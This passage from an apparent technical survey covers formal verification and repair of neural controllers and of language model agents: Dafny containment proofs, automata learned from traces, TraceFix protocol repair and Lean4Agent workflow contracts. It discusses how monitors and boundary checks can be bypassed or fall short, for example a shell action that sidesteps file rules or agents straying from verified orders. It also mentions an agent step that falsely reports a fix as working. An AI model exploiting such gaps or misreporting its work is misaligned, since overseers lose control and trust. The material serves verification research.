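The evidence for CartPole is weaker. König and colleagues took the part of the starting region that led to the first violation, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every box passed the step at which the original proof had failed. Those first violations were therefore spurious at that step, although a real one may have followed later. They argue that this did not harm the retraining, since trees trained on the counterexamples improved faster than the control. This is reasonable, as a region that almost leads to a violation is also useful for training.

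### Changing single cells

VESPA retrains the whole tree, so a repair can change what the controller does anywhere. ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, changes the action only in selected regions, which they call cells. They apply it to a type of controller designed for small, energy-efficient chips (Kresse and Lampert, 2025, *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*).

Such a controller first compares each input with a list of thresholds. With thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 metres, for example, a gap of 23 metres becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. The bits then pass through layers of small lookup tables, each with six input bits and one output bit. The controller counts the ones in the final layer and converts the count into an action. States that fall between the same thresholds produce the same bits and so the same action, which is why the state space divides into cells. In tests on five simulated robots,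 Kresse and Lampert's controllers earned returns comparable to those of ordinary networks on four, but about two thirds as high on the fifth.

The car from the beginning of this section can illustrate a repair. Suppose ReachECO is given that a collision is unsafe but not the losing set, and its only alternative action is full braking. The verifier moves forward from the start and finds the collision in the step that begins at 0.4 seconds. ReachECO then searches backwards for a state from which braking still prevents a collision. For each step it goes back, it requires the new plan to stay safe for one more step, so that the plan gets past the moment of the original collision.

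| Search begins at | Safe steps required | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 1 | Collision |
| 0.3 s | 2 | Collision |
| 0.2 s | 3 | Collision |
| 0.1 s | 4 | Collision |
| 0 s | 5 | Gaps of 14.5, 10, 6.5, 4 and 2.5 m |

The search succeeds at time 0, and ReachECO stores the constraint that the controller must brake in the cell containing this first state and in the cells that follow. If the controller already brakes in the later cells, the repair changes the action in only the first cell. The verifier then restarts from time 0, since the new action changes all later states. ReachECO can also add the four hopeless states to the losing set, so that if another run reaches one of them, it can detect the failure without repeating the search.

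The real calculation uses boxes instead of single states, and one action can lead to several boxes in different cells. The search must therefore find an action after which every possible box has a safe next action, and so on for the required number of steps.

### When two repairs conflict

Constraints from different failures may require different actions in the same cell. For example, a car driving towards a pillar has to steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre, but both positions can be in the same cell. The controller can take only one action per cell, so one of the two repairs would fail.

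ReachECO gives all the constraints to a solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller. Each constraint includes all the safe continuations that the search found, so the solver can choose among them. If there is still no solution, ReachECO moves the conflicting constraints back another step. One step earlier, the two positions may be in different cells, and the car can begin to steer in time. If the conflicting constraints all begin at the starting states, ReachECO cannot go back further and returns UNKNOWN.

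After the solver chooses the actions, ReachECO adds a small circuit to the controller. The circuit detects the repaired cells from the threshold bits and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the method, one of which is soundness. If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting states becomes unsafe within the stated horizon, or ever if the verifier reached a fixed point. This guarantee holds if the calculated sets include everything the system can do and the verifier recalculates every step that a repair might affect. For tasks with a goal, it ends when the system reaches the goal.

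The termination theorem guarantees that ReachECO stops with either a certified controller or UNKNOWN, provided that the numbers of starting boxes, cells, alternative actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. Each failure produces a constraint that the current controller violates, so that controller cannot return while the constraint is in force, and there are only finitely many others. ReachECO may replace an older constraint, but only with one that begins at the starting states, and it never drops constraints of that kind. This proof does not apply to repair loops that adjust real-valued weights, because they have infinitely many candidates.

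The theorem does not guarantee that ReachECO will stop soon. In one benchmark, the controller has 40,000 cells with up to nine choices each, so the number of possible controllers has more than 38,000 digits.

Completeness means that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists. It requires the search to try every action, and some controller with the same cells to pass the verifier's checks from every starting box. A safe controller does not count if it fails those checks because the boxes are too coarse. Kresse and colleagues call an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". They also prove a weaker version, in which the search only has to include the actions of one controller that would pass. Developers normally cannot know in advance whether the search includes those actions.

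### Results on three benchmarks

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on the car behind a lead vehicle, the docking spacecraft and a car that has to steer around two obstacles. All nine controllers ended with a proof.

| | Following car | Docking spacecraft | Steering car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe sampled runs before repair | 12.2% to 33.4% | 0%, 0% and 24.1% | 0% |
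| Cells changed | 153 on average | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time for repair and proof | 19 seconds on average | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 42 seconds |
| What the proof covers | All time | Until docking | Until the goal, for up to 100 steps |

For the following car, with starting gaps of up to 30 metres and 11 possible actions, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds if it did not record losing states and 29 seconds if it did. With gaps of up to 100 metres, the search with 11 actions was infeasible because it had to look 11 or more steps ahead. The 19 seconds in the table are for a search that tried only full braking, which the researchers knew to be the right response. Such a shortcut may not exist for a less familiar system.

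They also compared ReachECO with other ways of repairing controllers for the following car. Some of these need the losing set from the beginning.

| Method | Losing set given | Proof | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining the same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining an ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
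| Local patches for an ordinary network | Yes | No | 88 s | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a safety reward | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

Retraining also led to proofs, but it changed the controller's behaviour far more. The local patches changed it the least, partly because the ordinary network was safer to begin with, but the verifier could not handle the patched network. After fine-tuning with a safety reward, all five controllers still crashed in some sampled runs, so the researchers did not attempt a proof. ReachECO's repairs also raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861, because collisions carried a large penalty.

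The spacecraft result is the most impressive, because the tools in Sasaki and colleagues' competition could not solve that benchmark and ReachECO's proof covers a larger starting region. But Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers in a form that is easier to verify, and the competition's network still has no proof. The largest repair changed less than a thousandth of one percent of the cells, though the added circuit was almost as large as the original controller.

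Before the repair, none of 1,000 sampled runs of the steering car was unsafe, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Sampled runs almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO changed. Those changes may have removed rare real failures or spurious ones, and Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which. The proof is valid in either case.

### What the proofs assume

| | VESPA | ReachECO |
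|---|---|---|
| What the repair changes | Possibly the whole tree | Selected cells |
| Longest proof | 200 steps | All time, with a fixed point |
| States between decisions | Not checked | Checked |
| Guarantee of finding a repair | None | Only under the completeness conditions |
| Dynamics | Known and deterministic | Known equations |
| Sensors | Exact | Exact |
| Result without a proof | "Unsafe", or out of memory | UNKNOWN |

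Both methods need a model of how the system moves, which may not fit a real vehicle. In the following-car benchmark, full braking slows the car at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. A car that brakes at a tenth of that rate needs 180 metres to stop from 60 metres per second, instead of 18. The lead vehicle also never changes speed, whereas the competition has a benchmark in which the lead vehicle suddenly slows down. Marzari and colleagues list such mismatches between model and reality among the field's open problems.

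Neither method accounts for sensor errors. In the example, the repair makes the car brake in the cell that contains a gap of 20 metres. If the sensor reads slightly too high, the controller may look up the neighbouring cell, where the action is still to coast. To cover this case, the model would have to include every reading the sensor might give for each true state.

The proofs also hold only for the listed starting states. VESPA's MountainCarContinuous proof covers every possible starting position, but only with the car at rest. ReachECO's proof for the following car covers about 96% of the states from which an approaching car within 100 metres can still avoid a collision.

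A failed proof can mean different things. VESPA's "unsafe" may refer to a real or a spurious violation, and if the verifier runs out of memory, the steps it has already checked remain proved. ReachECO's UNKNOWN means it found no repair with the actions it tried and the sets it calculated, so a safe controller may still exist. In the competition, "unknown" means a tool found neither a proof nor an actual failing run. One tool returned "unknown" for the spacecraft over the full starting region, but proved the same controller safe when the limits on its starting speeds were halved.

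## From 2025: abstract models of language model agents

VESPA and ReachECO calculate reachable sets by looking up which action the controller takes in each region of states. Nobody can do this for a language model agent, whose input is text made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model must try every text to prove a property of all of them.

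Verification remains hard even with access to the weights. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a particular output, such as a forbidden one. No algorithm can always answer this question for a class of encoders common in theoretical work. An algorithm exists if the network calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real networks do, but it takes exponential time or more in the worst case. Limiting the length of the input also makes the question answerable in principle, though still hard. These results don't rule out methods that sometimes return no answer, as the verifiers for small controllers already do.

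The agent's surroundings are just as hard to describe. ReachECO had equations for how a car moves, but no equation gives a customer's next message or the contents of a web page.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) computes reachable sets in one special case, where the task has finitely many states and the agent chooses each action from the current state alone. A program describes each reachable state to the language model, reads an action from its reply and adds the states that can follow. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Querying the language models took most of the running time, and they generally performed worse than networks trained specifically for the tasks. The method does not fit an agent that remembers its conversation, because every new message puts the agent in a new state.

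### Four ways to represent the language model

Developers therefore replace the network with something simpler in the abstract model. They have four main options, and what a proof establishes depends on which they choose.

**Any action.** The agent in the model can output any action of the right type at any time, as in the refund example. A proof then shows that no run violates the property, whatever the language model does, as long as it can take only those actions. The proof cannot show that the agent will finish a task, because the model includes runs in which the agent never does anything useful.

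**Listed branches.** In this kind of model, the agent may choose any option that the developers have listed. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models teams of agents this way. If an agent may approve a draft or request revisions, the model checker explores both branches, even if the language model would almost never take one of them. The proof does not cover options missing from the list.

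*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each step in a workflow meets a contract, meaning that the step can produce its promised result whenever its starting conditions hold. The proof then shows that earlier steps establish those conditions. A separate check of actual runs tests whether the steps kept their contracts.

**Learned behaviour.** A program builds the model from recorded traces. A proof then covers only the behaviour in the learned model, which may leave out things the agent can do.

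Only the any-action model over-approximates the language model from the start. A model with listed branches also does so if code outside the language model blocks every unlisted option.

### An agent that can output anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied the any-action approach to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building language model agents. A framework is ordinary code that turns the language model's output into actions and carries them out. In PocketFlow, an agent is a graph of nodes, and each action determines which node runs next.

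The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the language model as a havoc oracle, a method with a return type but no body. The verifier has no information about the values this method returns except their type, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. PocketFlow's action type has four variants, but a request to read a file can name any path and a tool call can name any tool.

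Moon and Varshney's policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. If the language model generates a request for a password file outside the workspace, the framework must reject it. The proof shows that such a request has no effect, but does not rule out the language model generating one.

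### The refinement argument

The proof connects two descriptions of the system. The specification is an abstract state machine that captures the policy, and the operational model follows PocketFlow's main loop in more detail. Both receive the same actions and produce events, such as reading a file or, after a rejected request, doing nothing. Moon and Varshney prove three conditions:

1. The two machines start in matching states.
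2. If they are in matching states and the operational model takes a step, the specification can take a step with the same action and a matching event, after which their states still match.
3. If the specification's step obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the operational model.

They also prove that the specification obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The first two conditions guarantee that, for any run of the operational model, the specification has a run with the same actions, matched step by step. The specification's run obeys the policy, so the third condition implies that the operational model's run does too. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a forward-simulation refinement.

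As with the refund guard, the policy alone was too weak to serve as the invariant. The proof also needed facts about the operational model, for example that the length of its recorded history matches its step count.

### What can be enforced at the boundary

The method works for properties that refer only to the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. Moon and Varshney call these boundary-enforceable. Examples include bans on unauthorised network traffic, destructive file operations and irreversible payments. Honesty is not boundary-enforceable, because a program would have to interpret a message to tell whether it is deceptive.

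A boundary-enforceable policy can still be too weak. The PocketFlow policy checks which tool the agent calls, but not the call's arguments. If a refund tool were on the approved list, the agent could refund 80 euros twice without breaking any of the three rules. Adding the refund guard's limit would prevent this. The limit is boundary-enforceable because it depends only on the requested amount and the guard's records.

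As in the refund example, the proof still holds if developers replace the language model, even with a more capable one. A more capable model may plan better, but each of its actions is still a value of the same type. Moon and Varshney contrast this with safety training and with monitoring a model's written reasoning, which both rely on properties of the model that nobody can prove.

The proof assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the typed actions. A more capable model creates no new gaps in the framework, but it may be better at finding existing ones. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the framework in a sandbox to limit the damage from bugs and bypasses. The choice of actions also matters. If one action can run any shell command, the agent can use it to read files and bypass the rule about reading them.

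The operational model also differs from the running program. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, and in tests the compiled program recorded only permitted events when given a mix of permitted and forbidden actions. But the model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware, so the proof does not cover failures in those areas.

### A proof about an empty list

Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specification, the operational model and the proof. A language model that can see the framework's code might write a property that just describes what the code does, so they had the language model write the property without seeing the code. They then compared the results with those from a version that could see it.

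Each proof had to pass three checks before the final verification. The Dafny files had to be well formed, and the proof had to fail in two damaged versions, one with most of its invariant removed and one with a modelling error added. In four runs on two agents, every proof passed these checks and the final verification, which took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent.

One of the properties was nevertheless trivially true. The second agent retrieves documents and may open only those on an approved list, but the template for the property had a field for tool calls and none for documents. Because of this mismatch, the language model that could see the code left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true whichever documents the agent opened, because there were no tool calls to check. The language model that could not see the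 code recorded the documents as tool calls, so its version of the property did restrict them.

The three checks missed the problem because they tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list mentioned in a property is non-empty in at least one reachable state. Developers repairing an agent can also test whether the property rejects the original failing case. The PocketFlow proof started from a general policy, so there was no failing case to test.

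### Learning an automaton from traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built models of agents from traces, which are records of what the agents did. They reduced each message in a trace to an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. They then arranged the traces in a tree, in which traces share a path until they differ, and merged all points reached by the same activity.

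The result is a finite automaton with a start state and one state for each activity. It has an arrow from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in some trace. Finally, the program deletes any arrow that appears only once in the traces, unless it is the only arrow out of its state.

The researchers did this for 12 public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers or serve customers. The automata had between 7 and 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build. To test their fit, Cho and colleagues replayed traces that they had not used to build the automata and measured how much of each trace the automaton could follow before reaching a step with no matching arrow. The average was at least 99.7% on every dataset. On the datasets tested, the automata also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real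 sequences, so they were not simply accepting everything.

The researchers then used the automata to predict failures and the agent's next steps. They predicted failures with a classifier trained on measurements for each state, such as how often the agent visited it and how many errors occurred there. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. They had a language model predict next steps using either the automaton's probabilities or workflows from an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory.

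| Agent's task | States | Failure prediction (AUROC) | Next step correct, with automaton | Next step correct, with Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 43 | 0.941 | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 25 | 0.903 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| Airline support | 18 | 0.864 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 25 | 0.799 | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Retail support | 19 | 0.779 | 65.1% | 52.9% |
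| Computer use (OSWorld) | 27 | 0.774 | 70.7% | 55.0% |

The automaton gave better next-step predictions on all eight datasets in this comparison, though the researchers had used the retail data to choose how to present the automaton. Its contribution to failure prediction is less clear. Whether a trace fits the automaton barely predicts whether the run failed, so the prediction relies on the extra measurements. For the coding agent, a classifier using measurements organised by state reached an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.793 for the same kind of classifier without the automaton.

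A simple monitor based on the automaton flagged failing coding runs about a third of the way through, on average. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

### Why unobserved behaviour may be missing

Cho and colleagues use their automata for prediction and monitoring, not for proofs. A developer could run a model checker on such an automaton, but the result would not carry over to the agent as the PocketFlow proof does.

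Suppose a shop has recorded hundreds of refund runs, and the only activities are "look up", "refund" and "reply". In some runs the agent looks up the order, refunds it and replies. In others it looks up the order again before replying. In one run, a refund times out and the agent immediately sends it again. Only that run has an arrow from "refund" to "refund", so the program deletes the arrow as a rare digression. A model checker would then prove that the agent never issues two refunds in a row, although the shop has a recording of it doing so.

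The same automaton also contains runs that nobody has seen. Because "refund" can follow "look up" and "look up" can follow "refund", the automaton allows the agent to alternate between them indefinitely. Merging combines observed pairs of activities in new ways but never adds a new pair. The automaton may therefore contain spurious violations and omit real ones.

Traces show only what an agent has done, so no number of them gives a program a firm basis for deciding which unobserved steps are impossible. Cho and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that examples of this kind are not enough to identify the full set of sequences a system can produce.

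More traces reduce the risk of missing a step. If an automaton should have r arrows and each appears in a run with probability at least p, the number of independent runs that will show all of them with 95% confidence is

N = ln(r / 0.05) / p.

For the coding agent, with 51 arrows and p = 1%, this gives about 693 runs. For steps that occur in one run in 10,000, it gives about 69,000 runs. Both figures are slightly too low because the calculation ignores the deletion of arrows that appear only once.

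Changing the language model can also introduce new steps. Cho and colleagues had traces from four language models for the three kinds of customer support. An automaton built from one model's runs could replay only 96.2% to 99.0% of another model's runs on average. An automaton built from all four replayed every model's runs completely. The researchers take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape behaviour more than the language model does. That may be true of common behaviour, but a fifth model could still take a step that none of the four took. The PocketFlow proof would already cover such a step.

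*ProbGuard* (2025) also learns a model from traces, with a probability attached to each step. It guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the learned probabilities are close to the true ones if there are enough runs. The model can be used to estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, but it does not prove that the agent cannot reach one. It also includes only states that appeared in the sampled runs.

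### Revising a finite set of rules

Another option is to make the controller simple enough to inspect. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) represents an agent's controller as a finite list of prioritized rules. Diagnostic tests detect particular kinds of failure, and each kind has a predefined edit, which adds a rule, deletes one or changes a priority. The edited controller then runs in simulations that were not part of the repair.

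Garrone tried this on a simplified inventory problem, in which the controller orders stock under financial constraints. There were three outcomes:

- Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could repair them.
- Some edits partly repaired a failure but broke another threshold or guardrail, so the procedure rejected them.
- One edit repaired a controller whose orders had become too volatile.

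Garrone had caused the volatility by removing a rule that smoothed the orders. This case favours the method because adding a rule is one of the edits it allows.

The method tests repairs rather than proving them correct, despite the word "verification" in the title. A repair that passes the fresh simulations may still fail in one that nobody ran. The rejected repairs are still a useful result, because a procedure that checked only the original failure might have accepted them.

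### The refund agent under each choice

The four choices lead to quite different proofs for the agent that refunded 160 euros on an 80-euro order.

| The agent in the model | What a proof could show | How the real agent could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requests any refund at any time, subject to Repair B's guard | Refunds never exceed the sum paid | A refund bypasses the guard |
| After a timeout, either waits or hands the case to a person | No second refund follows a timeout | The agent sends the refund again, which is not a listed branch |
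| Never requests more than the sum paid, less completed and pending refunds | Refunds never exceed the sum paid | The agent breaks this contract |
| Follows an automaton learned from its tool calls | One refund never directly follows another | The agent takes a step missing from the automaton, or refunds the wrong amount |

The learned automaton is the least suitable here because it records tool names but not amounts of money, so developers cannot state the original property in it. In the customer support data that Cho and colleagues used, successful and failed runs produced identical automata.

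The proof with listed branches and the proof with a contract would both have succeeded for the unrepaired agent, because each assumes that the behaviour that caused the incident won't occur. For either proof to support a repair, developers have to enforce its assumption in code. Repair B's guard enforces the contract, so the proof no longer has to assume that the language model will stay within the limit.

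## 2026: repairing coordination protocols and workflows

TraceFix and Lean4Agent, which model agents with listed branches and with contracts, can also repair them. TraceFix (Xia and colleagues, May 2026) repairs the protocol several agents follow to work together. Lean4Agent (Wang and colleagues, June 2026) revises a workflow after a failed run.

### How agents that share resources get stuck

Agents that work at the same time can fail even when each does its own job well. In one of the tasks that Xia and colleagues designed, developers add features to a shared code repository and a test runner builds the result. Only one agent at a time may use the repository or the build server, so an agent has to take a lock before using either. The first version of the protocol allowed this sequence:

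| Event | Developer | Test runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locks the repository | |
| 2 | | Locks the build server |
| 3 | Waits for the build server | |
| 4 | | Waits for the repository |

Neither agent can ever continue, which is called a deadlock. If the developer takes both locks before the test runner starts, the run succeeds, so the fault can go undetected through many tests. In the repaired protocol, the developer releases the repository and never locks the build server.

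Two agents with ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and ordinary testing covers very few of these. A model checker can cover them all because many orders lead to the same state. If the steps do not affect each other, the state depends only on how many steps each agent has completed, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 states.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

TraceFix starts with a plain-English description of the task. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments, first declares which agents take part, which resources they share and which channels they can use. Most resources are locks, but some are counters for a limited supply, such as laboratory samples. A channel carries messages in one direction, delivers them in order and accepts only listed message types, such as "submit" or "revise". An ordinary program rejects declarations with obvious errors, such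 as a channel to an agent that does not exist.

The language model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code. In these steps, agents send and receive messages and take and release locks. Where an agent has a choice, the code lists the options in an "either/or" statement. A translator turns the PlusCal code into TLA+, which describes a system as a set of states and the transitions between them. The model checker TLC then searches every state the agents can reach, whatever they choose and in whatever order they act.

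TLC checks four main properties:

- Two agents never hold the same lock.
- The agents never reach a deadlock.
- No agent finishes while still holding a lock.
- No messages are left in the channels when all the agents have finished.

These properties are the same for every task, so developers do not have to derive a property from an incident. The failing case is a counterexample from TLC. The language model receives the counterexample's trace and the current code, edits the agents' steps and submits them to TLC again. This is close to the CEGIS loop, with a language model as the synthesizer. The language model could undo an earlier repair, but TLC rechecks the whole formal model in every round and would find the old failure.

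The search is limited to a fixed number of agents and, by default, three waiting messages per channel. TLC reports a run that exceeds the message limit as a violation instead of ignoring it, so a protocol that passes never has more than three messages waiting in any channel of the model.

### A revision that nobody was waiting for

In the largest task, seven agents use six locks and 17 channels to produce a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a subtopic, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer approves the sections or asks for revisions, and an editor assembles the paper.

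TLC found a deadlock in the first protocol and returned a trace of 97 steps. The data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. The reviewer asked the fourth researcher for a revision, so that researcher sent new data to the analyst and waited for new figures. The analyst had already finished and never read the message. The reviewer kept waiting for the revised section, and the editor kept waiting for the reviewer.

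The first repair had the analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order. It also replaced the fixed number of requests with a flag for each researcher that records whether they have finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, because it stopped after a set number of approvals. The second repair gave it flags too, and added a message that researchers send when they need no more reviews.

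After these two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation. The trace involved only the fourth researcher, but the proof covers late revisions by any researcher, in any order the model allows. It does not cover a team with an eighth agent or the quality of the survey.

### How often the loop succeeded

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks of their own, in 16 groups, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. All 48 protocols eventually passed TLC, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy protocols passed at the first attempt, compared with only four of the 16 hard ones. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. TLC's final check took less than a minute for every task.

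The language model made 29 repairs, 20 of them in response to deadlocks. In seven of these deadlocks, an agent had committed to waiting for one message before it was clear that the message would come. In six, an agent had stopped too early, like the data analyst. The nine tasks with locks but no channels all passed at the first attempt. A well-known solution to such tasks is for every agent to take its locks in the same order, for example alphabetically, which prevents circular waits.

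Five repairs followed a timeout, in which TLC ran out of time before reaching an answer. The language model responded by lowering the limit on waiting messages or simplifying how agents retry failed steps. The simplified retries applied only to the formal model, and the agents in the simulated task could still retry in the original way. Such a model is no longer an over-approximation of the agents' behavior, so its proof covers less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it semantic drift.

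They also repeated the check on five hard tasks with many channels, using limits of three, five and seven messages and allowing five minutes per check. Four tasks passed at all three limits. The fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out even with a limit of three, so its original pass probably depended on a lower limit.

### Do verified protocols work better in practice?

TraceFix copies each agent's verified PlusCal steps into its prompt word for word. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the declaration does not allow. Two experiments with simulated tasks tested how well this works.

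The paired experiment tested the repair itself. For each of 15 tasks, it compared a protocol that had passed TLC with one that had not, using the same monitor for both. Each kind of protocol had 135 runs, for a total of 270, and some runs included one or two injected faults.

| | Protocol that failed TLC | Protocol that passed TLC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | 31.1% | 14.1% |
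| Average share of objectives met | 72.6% | 82.1% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. The difference between the protocols was smallest without injected faults, and it was less consistent for tasks whose first protocol had timed out. This makes sense because TLC had not found a fault in those protocols, so their repairs may only have made them easier to check.

The task with the developers and the test runner was one of the 15. TLC had proved that the unrepaired protocol could deadlock, but none of its nine runs did, which would have given developers little reason to suspect it. The agents still did worse with it when two faults were injected, meeting 70.8% of their objectives, compared with 100% under the repaired protocol.

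The main comparison tested four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks, with two language models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row.

| How the agents ran | All objectives met | Average share of objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the protocol, with the monitor | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% |
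| The same prompts, without checks on channels and locks | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that controls all messages and locks | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% |

The first two rows differ only in the monitor, so the fall from 21.1% to 8.8% is evidence for the monitor, not the proof. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. It also mattered more with the weaker model, gpt-5-nano. Switching to that model lowered the average share of objectives met by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points without either.

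The 14.1% and 8.8% figures are both for verified protocols running under the monitor, but on different tasks. The paired experiment required a failing protocol for every task, so it presumably used the 18 tasks that had needed repair, 12 of which were hard. The main comparison also included the 30 tasks whose protocols passed on the first attempt.

### Why verified agents still deadlock

The monitor checks whether an operation is allowed but not whether it comes at the right time. Suppose the survey team runs with its repaired protocol, and the data analyst is prompted to continue until every researcher has finished, but its language model mistakenly ends the task after four requests. The fourth researcher then sends new data and waits, as in the original trace. Every message in this run uses a declared channel and a permitted label, so the monitor rejects none of them. The proof is still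 correct, because in the PlusCal model the analyst never stops early.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8%, about 38 runs, to such departures from the verified order. This may not explain all of them, because the figure combines deadlocks with livelocks and TLC did not check for livelock. The researchers omitted that check because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times. Agents could therefore follow a verified protocol exactly and still revise the same draft forever.

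The obvious remedy is for the monitor to enforce the order as well, by recording where each agent is in its protocol and rejecting any step that does not come next. Xia and colleagues call this the most immediate open direction. It would stop an agent from taking a wrong step, but it could not make the analyst carry on working. For a single agent, *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces order by offering the language model only the tools allowed at that point.

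In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) use ordinary code instead of the language model to control the order of messages. Developers write one workflow for the whole team, and a program derives each agent's part from it. The code sends and receives the messages, and calls the language model only to produce their contents or make a listed decision. When one agent chooses a branch, the code tells the others that need to know, so no agent waits for a message from the branch not taken. The researchers proved in Lean that programs derived this way never deadlock. The analyst could not stop early under this scheme, because its language model would not decide when to stop.

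An agent can act on old information even if all messages arrive in the right order. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adds conditions that depend on what an agent has learned from the others. For example, an agent may merge a patch only if the latest test result it knows of is a pass for the current version. If a later test has failed but the agent hasn't received the result yet, it still merges the patch.

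The mediator in the main comparison had the fewest deadlocks, but its strict control left it no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, and fewer than half its runs met every objective. Some teams could avoid this tradeoff by using only one agent. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a single agent working in sequence cost about 10 cents per run instead of 19, but took 304 seconds instead of 93.

### Contracts between the steps of a workflow

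Lean4Agent checks workflows, which divide a task into steps with written instructions. A workflow for fixing a software bug might tell the language model to explore the code, reproduce the bug, fix it, verify the fix and submit the result. Wang and colleagues check each workflow in three layers, two of them before the agent runs.

| Layer | What it checks | A fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the data each step reads will exist by then | Four searches run in parallel, but no step collects their results |
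| Contracts | Whether earlier steps provide what each step needs | A step expects quotations with page numbers, but the previous step supplies none |
| Recorded run | Whether each step delivered what it promised | A step reports that a fix works although tests still fail |

Each contract has a precondition and a postcondition, and the contract layer assumes the following about every step:

for every Π that satisfies the precondition, the step can produce some Π′ that satisfies the postcondition.

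Here Π stands for the facts that hold before the step, and Π′ for those that hold after it. Lean accepts the assumption as an axiom, without proof. The assumption is only that the step can succeed, not that it will. The proof gives no information about how often the steps or the workflow succeed. If each of five steps kept its contract 95% of the time, independently of the others, the workflow would succeed only about 77% of the time.

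A language model writes the contracts, because writing them by hand would take too long. The researchers checked all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows from their main experiments and found 36 translation mistakes, most of which made a condition too easy to satisfy. Correcting the mistakes did not change whether any workflow passed, so they do not explain the results below.

### Do workflows that pass solve more problems?

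Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 candidate workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they chose three workflows that passed the contract check and three that failed it, and ran them with five language models. One benchmark was 50 software bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified that would each take a human engineer more than an hour to fix. The other was 100 multiple-choice questions from ELAIP-Bench about AI papers.

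| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 58.27% solved | 43.47% solved | 14.80 points |
| Questions about papers | 36.60% correct | 27.53% correct | 9.07 points |

The differences are large, but each group contains only three workflows, which may differ in other ways. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the faults themselves mattered. In one failing workflow for software bugs, each step started without the conversation from earlier steps, although its instructions referred to that conversation. The researchers replaced these steps with ones that keep the conversation, and the workflow then passed the contract check. Its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. They also repaired a workflow that judged each answer to a question but did not pass its reasons on to the final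 step. Its accuracy with GLM-5 rose from 22% to 43%.

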